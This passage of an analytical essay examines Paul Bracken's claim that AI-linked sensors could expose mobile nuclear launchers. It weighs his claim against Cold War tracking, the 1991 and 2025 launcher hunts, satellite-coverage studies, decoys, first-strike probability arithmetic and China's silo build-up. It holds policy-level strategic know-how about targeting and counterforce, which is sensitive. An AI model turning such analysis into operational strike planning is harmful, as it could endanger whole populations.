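A state could also respond with decoys. Suppose it mixes 20 real launchers with 80 convincing fakes, and the attacker finds all 100 vehicles but has only 50 weapons. On average, ten real launchers survive. But a decoy has to fool several kinds of sensor at once. A system that combines many touchpoints would soon flag a fake launcher with no fuel truck or crew phones nearby.

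AI could supply some of the missing evidence. In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces fake data while another tries to tell it from real data, and each improves by competing with the other. Bracken expects states to use the method to fake images, voices and intercepted messages, so that an enemy misjudges the missiles' location and readiness. But a fake convoy meant to protect the real missiles could convince the enemy that a real dispersal had begun. Bracken also lists false-flag warnings as a possible use, so a third party might fake a dispersal to start a fight.

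The United States would have to decide how hard to search. If it makes no effort, Bracken says, it accepts that North Korea can inflict unacceptable damage on it, which would greatly restrict what it can do in East Asia. If it makes an all-out effort, China and Russia will see that the same sensors could find their missiles. He thinks an openly declared all-out effort against Chinese and Russian missiles would make a nuclear arms race nearly certain. He describes choices between these extremes but does not say which he would pick.

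Bracken doubts the new arms race will produce arsenals as large as those of the Cold War, because he expects states to compete mainly in algorithms and in how fast they process information. Even so, a fivefold increase would be a big change for a country with 20 missiles.

### The 1980s and buying time

Bracken's precedent for such a race among the major powers is the 1980s, when the United States combined several new technologies. Its missiles carried several warheads, each able to hit a separate target and accurate enough to threaten Soviet silos. Its navy hunted Soviet missile submarines. President Reagan's proposed missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, was meant to stop any surviving missiles that the Soviets fired in retaliation. Together these gave the United States a first-strike capability in theory, and Bracken says this led to paranoia and dangerous nuclear practices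 in Moscow. He fears that AI-guided tracking, combined with cyberattacks and both nuclear and conventional strikes, could have a similar effect on China.

The United States never built Reagan's missile shield, which supports Bracken's point that a first strike can cause alarm without being practical. The comparison is less useful for predicting what such alarm leads to, because in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to abolish their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, including mobile ones.

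Bracken says arms races have phases. The United States built up its nuclear forces as fast as it could in the 1950s, then turned to arms control and détente in the mid-1960s. He expects a similar turn eventually and wants to bring it forward by several years. He recommends starting to talk now about the long-term hazards, which he says no nuclear power has seriously analysed because each is concentrating on not falling behind.

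He takes this approach from Herman Kahn, who argued in 1960 that the real purpose of arms control was to "buy time", even though nobody knew what to do with the time. Bracken admits that he has no strategy for keeping the new technologies out of nuclear rivalry. His most practical suggestion is to study partial dispersals and similar signals in advance, because White House staff could not work out what they meant during a crisis. Such studies would be inexpensive. Buying time is harder because, by Bracken's own account, the technologies come mainly from commercial markets, so phones, cameras and AI would keep improving while governments talked.

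### The 2026 restatement

Bracken widened the argument in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, where he writes that international security will become "intrinsically more dangerous, perhaps unacceptably so" over the next 15 years. He attributes this to structural changes rather than to any government's policy or the outcome of current wars. New technologies, many of them linked by AI, are changing warfare. Nuclear weapons have returned to strategic competition and are more deeply embedded in international politics than in the Cold War. Economic power and advanced technology are also spreading to parts of the world that used to have little of either.

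The essay appeared in *Challenges in the Second Nuclear Century*, a 2026 issue of Orbis. The issue's editors note that the contributors do not necessarily agree on where the new challenges come from. Bracken's forecast would be hard to test because he doesn't give a probability of war or a measure of danger.

Bracken also says that competition in technology is unpredictable. Nobody knows at first how well a new system will perform, and no advantage lasts long, because rivals copy it or find a counter. This complicates his case about missiles. If he is right, states that hide missiles will sometimes regain the advantage, and a government may not know during a crisis whether its own missiles are safe.

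The essay also extends the hunt from missiles to aircraft carriers, satellites, submarines, aircraft and groups of leaders. Bracken's methods suit some of these targets better than others. Leaders, like missile crews, travel with guards, drivers and phones, though killing leaders could trigger the delegated launch orders that he described in 1983. Most satellites follow predictable orbits, so tracking them was already fairly easy. Phone networks and security cameras would mostly help find submarines in port, because they can't detect them underwater. If some other sensor could find submarines at sea, the consequences would be serious for Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on them.

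Bracken's *New War Machines*, forthcoming from Yale University Press in 2027, covers a still wider range of weapons. According to the announcement, these include killer drones, lasers, quantum radar and designer bioweapons, with AI coordinating them. Bracken analyses future wars and arms races using "possible worlds" theory, which, according to the announcement, people already use in AI, technology management and business. One bookseller lists the publication date as 26 January 2027, and a Swedish bookseller lists it as 13 April.

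## Whether the hunt works: scholars and wars, 2015 to 2026

Bracken gives no detection rates, so the best checks on his forecast come from scholars who have counted satellites, roads and warheads, and from air forces that have hunted launchers in wartime. Their results differ widely, partly because North Korea is much easier to search than China.

### Cold War tracking

Bracken writes that until quite recently an attacker had almost no way to kill a moving target except with a massive barrage. The American political scientists Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green had already disputed the usual picture of Cold War tracking in their 2015 paper *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, which drew on declassified documents, official histories and officers' recollections.

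Their evidence is strongest for submarines. A network of underwater microphones called SOSUS picked up Soviet submarines hundreds of miles away, and American attack submarines then followed them, sometimes for a whole patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided with the ones they were trailing at least three times. Later Soviet submarines carried longer-range missiles, so they could stay close to home, where they were harder to trail. But Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, recalled that the navy could identify Soviet submarines by hull number and knew which were in port and which were at sea.

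The record on mobile missiles is patchier. In July 1985, the year the Soviet Union deployed the road-mobile SS-25, the Reagan administration ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to an official history of the National Security Agency (NSA), the standard was to destroy at least 50 to 75 percent of the force. An SS-25 travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a field kitchen and guards, any of which might use the radio. Satellites could locate a transmitter only to within several kilometres. But if the NSA decoded a crew's report that it had reached a numbered site, and analysts already knew where that site was, they could tell where the launcher was.

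Long and Green think the United States had at least some success with these methods. Censors blacked out the two pages on the subject in the NSA history, so part of their case is inference. The most ambitious project, a stealthy drone that would have watched launchers continuously, never entered service because the Cold War ended first.

This corrects Bracken's history more than it damages his argument. If 1980s equipment could follow some launchers, he is right that radios and support vehicles give them away, but AI and cheap sensors are less of a break with the past than he suggests. The article also supports him that a hunter needs years of study, since analysts had to learn the missiles' movements before a crisis. Long and Green agree with him about barrages. With only a rough position for a launcher, the United States would have had to cover a large area with nuclear warheads. They take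 no position on whether a first strike would have worked. Meeting the official standard against 20 launchers would have left between five and ten.

### Launcher hunts in wartime

In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud launchers. Aircrews reported destroying about 80, but the official survey after the war could not confirm that any had been destroyed.

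Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a poor guide to a nuclear war. The Americans had not mapped Iraq's launch sites and hiding places beforehand. Iraqi crews communicated by landline and courier, which left little to intercept. A Scud weighed less than half as much as an SS-25 and was easier to hide. Pilots had little reason to take big risks to destroy an inaccurate conventional missile that could not reach the United States. Nuclear missiles would also have reached the launchers faster than the bombers did, and could have missed by more and still destroyed them.

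Some of these reasons are better than others. Washington has had decades to map North Korea's launch sites, so the lack of preparation in 1991 is weak evidence about a war there. But a nuclear state could use couriers too. Long and Green reply that couriers would slow its orders, restrict where launchers could go, and perhaps force it to give crews launch authority in advance. A government that expected to lose all its missiles might accept those drawbacks. The point about nuclear missiles does not support Bracken's argument, because he worries most about a conventional strike.

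Larger rockets seem easier to hunt. In Lebanon in 2006, the Israeli air force destroyed most of Hezbollah's longest-range rockets on the first day of the war but failed against the smaller ones.

Israel had a much larger test in June 2025, when it fought Iran for twelve days. Israel quickly gained control of the air over western Iran, so its aircraft and drones could wait for launchers to appear. The Israeli military said it had destroyed about half of Iran's launchers. Iran was still firing missiles on the last morning, just before the ceasefire. That is the attacker's own count, and the 1991 Scud hunt is a reason to be careful with such counts, but even a much lower figure would be a great improvement on 1991.

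Destroying half of a conventional missile force is very useful, because fewer missiles land on the attacker's cities each night. Destroying only half of a nuclear force could be a catastrophe, because the surviving missiles could be fired in retaliation. A launcher also reveals its position when it fires, which helps an air force that can accept the first salvo, but an attacker trying to prevent nuclear retaliation has to find the launchers before they fire.

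No attacker could count on that kind of air control over Russia or China. Long and Green suggested that the RQ-170, an American stealth drone, might slip into western China from Afghanistan through northern Pakistan. But Iran had acquired a crashed RQ-170 in 2011, and American forces left Afghanistan in 2021. Among nuclear states, the Iranian case applies best to North Korea, which has weaker air defences and about one-eightieth of China's area.

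### Watching the roads

The American political scientists Lieber and Press made the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming easier to destroy in *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). They argue that accurate weapons have made hardened sites easier to destroy, and that better sensors are making hidden forces easier to find. To test the claim about sensors, they mapped how much of North Korea's road network modern sensors could cover, and concluded that mobile launchers there were highly exposed.

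In *Article Review 88*, Ludvik (2017), of Charles University in Prague, called Lieber and Press's mapping impressive but thought readers could easily come away with an exaggerated idea of how vulnerable mobile launchers are. He pointed to a footnote in which Lieber and Press admit that the results do not transfer directly to much bigger countries such as Russia and China. A sensor that covers a road also has to distinguish the launcher from other traffic.

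In *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, Fetter and Sankaran (2024) examined the coverage problem for large countries. Satellites with ordinary cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they get in about 30 percent of hours over land. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather at two submarine bases and two bomber bases in the United States, and found that all four would have been visible at once less than 1 percent of the time.

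Radar works at night and through cloud, but it has been expensive. In 2007 the Congressional Budget Office studied a system of 21 radar satellites that would have cost between $66 billion and $95 billion to build and run for 20 years. It could have imaged a given area in one-metre detail only 20 to 40 percent of the time. Raising that to 75 percent would have taken 88 satellites, and each extra one would have cost about $1 billion.

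Radar satellites have since become far cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5 million to $10 million each. But Fetter and Sankaran estimate that each one surveys only about a hundredth of the area that one of the 2007 designs would have covered. On that crude measure, matching 88 large satellites would take 8,800 small ones and cost $44 billion to $88 billion before launch, so the saving is smaller than the price of one satellite suggests. Still, a fleet that large is no longer far-fetched, since SpaceX had more than 5,800 Starlink communication satellites working in orbit by April 2024.

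### Decoys, tunnels and false alarms

Even perfect sensor coverage would not solve the problem of recognising targets. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile carried inside a vehicle that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry and weighed about the same as a loaded one. Hundreds of thousands of such lorries used Soviet roads, and even the sharpest satellite picture would not have shown the difference.

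Software that searches this much traffic has to be extremely accurate. Fetter and Sankaran warn that even if it mistakes an ordinary vehicle for a launcher only 0.01 percent of the time, it could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million ordinary vehicles per launcher, which is a reasonable assumption for China but not for North Korea, where few people own cars.

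Combining sensors, as Bracken proposes, could greatly reduce the number of false targets. Suppose a second sensor checks every vehicle that the first one flags, and it too is wrong 0.01 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the average number of false targets falls from 100 to 0.01. But an enemy will try to make the errors coincide. A decoy with the right shape, a warm engine and a working military radio may fool the camera, the heat sensor and the radio receiver together. Fetter and Sankaran think a state could cheaply deploy hundreds of decoy transmitters for every real one and use AI to write convincing messages for them.

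They also describe a US Air Force experiment with software that looked for missiles. It did well on pictures like those it had trained on. When testers changed the viewing angle and the number of missiles, it was right about 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. That experiment dates from 2021 or earlier, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. The same paper cites a 2020 study that called continued progress in deep learning economically unsustainable, but that progress has continued. The paper's arguments about physical limits, such as cloud, radar coverage and missile flight times, have held up much better than its doubts about AI.

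A state hiding its launchers can also jam radars, cover the launchers with radar-absorbing material, send radio messages in very short bursts, or move the launchers underground. According to the Washington think tank CSIS, North Korea's missile bases almost always have underground shelters for their launchers, and most of the bases are in narrow, dead-end mountain valleys. No camera or radar in space can show whether such a shelter holds a launcher. The valley is less of an advantage once the launcher has to leave, because there may be only one road out and a drone could watch it.

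### Hitting every launcher

An attacker who has found a launcher still has to hit it. Long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and cruise missiles fired from a safe distance would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. The United States does not let its nuclear missiles receive new target information in flight, for fear of enemy interference. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that destroying a launcher confined to a single road would take at least several nuclear warheads and perhaps a dozen. If the launcher could use several roads or drive across country, the attacker would need at least several dozen. Destroying 20 such launchers could take 700 warheads or more.

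Suppose the attacker also solves that problem and has a 90 percent chance of hitting each of 20 launchers, independently. The chance of hitting them all is still only about 12 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, it is about 82 percent, so at least one launcher would survive nearly one time in five. To be 95 percent sure of hitting all 20, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.7 percent against each. This arithmetic is illustrative and comes from none of these studies.

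The attacker's chance of success falls as the force grows or the job has more steps. An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers has only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If finding, identifying, following and hitting a launcher each succeed 97 percent of the time, the attacker has only about an 89 percent chance of destroying it.

Shared failures would change these odds a lot. If a tracking system depends on one hacked network and the hack works nine times out of ten, the attacker destroys all 20 launchers when it works and none when it fails. Each launcher still has a 90 percent chance of destruction and the average number of survivors is still two, but the chance of destroying all 20 rises from 12 to 90 percent. The attacker also has a 10 percent chance of facing all 20 missiles, which was practically impossible when the failures were independent.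 Any calculation that treats launchers like separate coin tosses therefore understates the chance of both the best and the worst outcomes.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argue that AI will probably not end nuclear deterrence, largely because of this need for near-certainty. They made the case in a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article and an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit with a podcast. They accept that AI is well suited to the search. American agencies probably have far more pictures and intercepts than their analysts can read, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives the software examples to learn from. AI might shrink by orders of magnitude the area an attacker has to search or bomb.

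But the attacker would have to find every launcher within minutes or hours and destroy them all at nearly the same time, along with the enemy's silos and submarines. One surviving submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender can respond with simple measures, such as netting over roads, dummy launchers or faster driving. Nobody can rehearse the whole attack on the real target. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that listed the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons as completely certain.

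In *Living with Uncertainty* (2020), the Chinese scholar Wu Riqiang modelled a nuclear exchange and found that China's ability to retaliate after a first strike was, and always had been, far from assured. He argued that China had relied instead on its enemy's uncertainty about whether a first strike would destroy all of China's nuclear weapons. So he agrees with Lieber and Press that the force was vulnerable, and with Lalwani and Winter-Levy that a vulnerable force can still deter.

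The historical record fits Wu's view. Ludvik notes that stronger powers have considered disarming a small nuclear state several times, but none of those crises ended in an attack on its nuclear weapons. He credits conventional deterrence, alliances, norms and geography. Those restraints do not depend on how well the missiles are hidden, though nobody knows whether they would hold if an attack looked much more likely to succeed.

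### If AI outruns the countermeasures

The reassuring argument depends on defenders having time to respond. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Luisa Rodriguez, kept raising the possibility that they wouldn't have it. In a "fast takeoff", AI would improve so quickly that the leading country might find its rival's missiles before the rival had put up netting or built decoys. Lalwani agreed that this "could really change the calculus". Winter-Levy added that AI might invent detection methods that nobody can now anticipate, and he didn't rule out temporary advantages like the one the US Navy had over Soviet submarines.

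Lieber and Press had already explained why such a window would be dangerous. A force that relies on hiding can go from safe to completely exposed almost overnight. Its owner may not find out, and would then have no reason to start countermeasures.

This seems the best argument for taking Bracken's forecast seriously beyond small countries. It is most convincing for tasks that depend mostly on software, such as breaking into a phone network or searching twenty years of stored satellite pictures for patterns that analysts missed. A much better AI could do that within days with existing sensors, but it could not put thousands of radar satellites into orbit or shorten a missile's flight that quickly. Defenders also already have tunnels, and a crew can stop using its radio in an afternoon. The attacker's leaders would still have to risk their cities on a system that had never been used against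 the real target, although a long run of correct predictions about where launchers would turn up might persuade them.

### China's build-up

In May 2019, the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency forecast that China would double its nuclear forces over the next decade. Commenting on the forecast, Bracken suggested that better tracking explains China's build-up. Later events partly test that suggestion.

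The forecast was right that China's stockpile would grow, but its figure was far too low. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads. By mid-2024 its estimate had roughly tripled, to more than 600. In December 2025 the Pentagon said the total had stayed in the low 600s through 2024, and it still expected China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

In 2021 American researchers found from commercial satellite pictures that China was building about 300 new missile silos in its northern and western deserts. The cause is hard to establish, but the silos would make sense if China had begun to doubt whether its missile trucks could hide. Anyone can buy a picture of the silos, so if they survive an attack, it will be because there are too many to destroy.

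Better accuracy has made hardened silos harder to rely on. Lieber and Press calculate that the best American submarine-launched warhead had a 9 percent chance of destroying a typical hardened silo in 1985 and an 80 percent chance in 2017. Their Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, puts the newer figure at about 90 percent. Attackers used to avoid aiming several warheads at one silo, because a near miss would throw up dust that could wreck the next warhead. Modern warheads rarely miss, and when one fails, it is usually because a malfunction kept it from exploding, so it raises no dust.

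If each warhead had an independent 80 percent chance of destroying its target, firing two at each of 300 silos would destroy 96 percent of them and leave 12. The attack would use 600 warheads, more than a third of the 1,550 that the United States could deploy under the New START treaty before it expired in February 2026. China could make the United States target all 300 silos without putting a missile in each one.

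The silos are consistent with a fear of being tracked, but they fit other motives just as well. The Pentagon thinks China wants them partly so that it can launch on warning. American missile defences are another likely reason to want more missiles, and Fetter and Sankaran think those defences are probably the main reason China and Russia are developing long-range nuclear gliders. Beijing may also have decided that a great power should have a larger arsenal. It is still building road-mobile missiles alongside the silos, which suggests it doesn't think the Americans can already find them.
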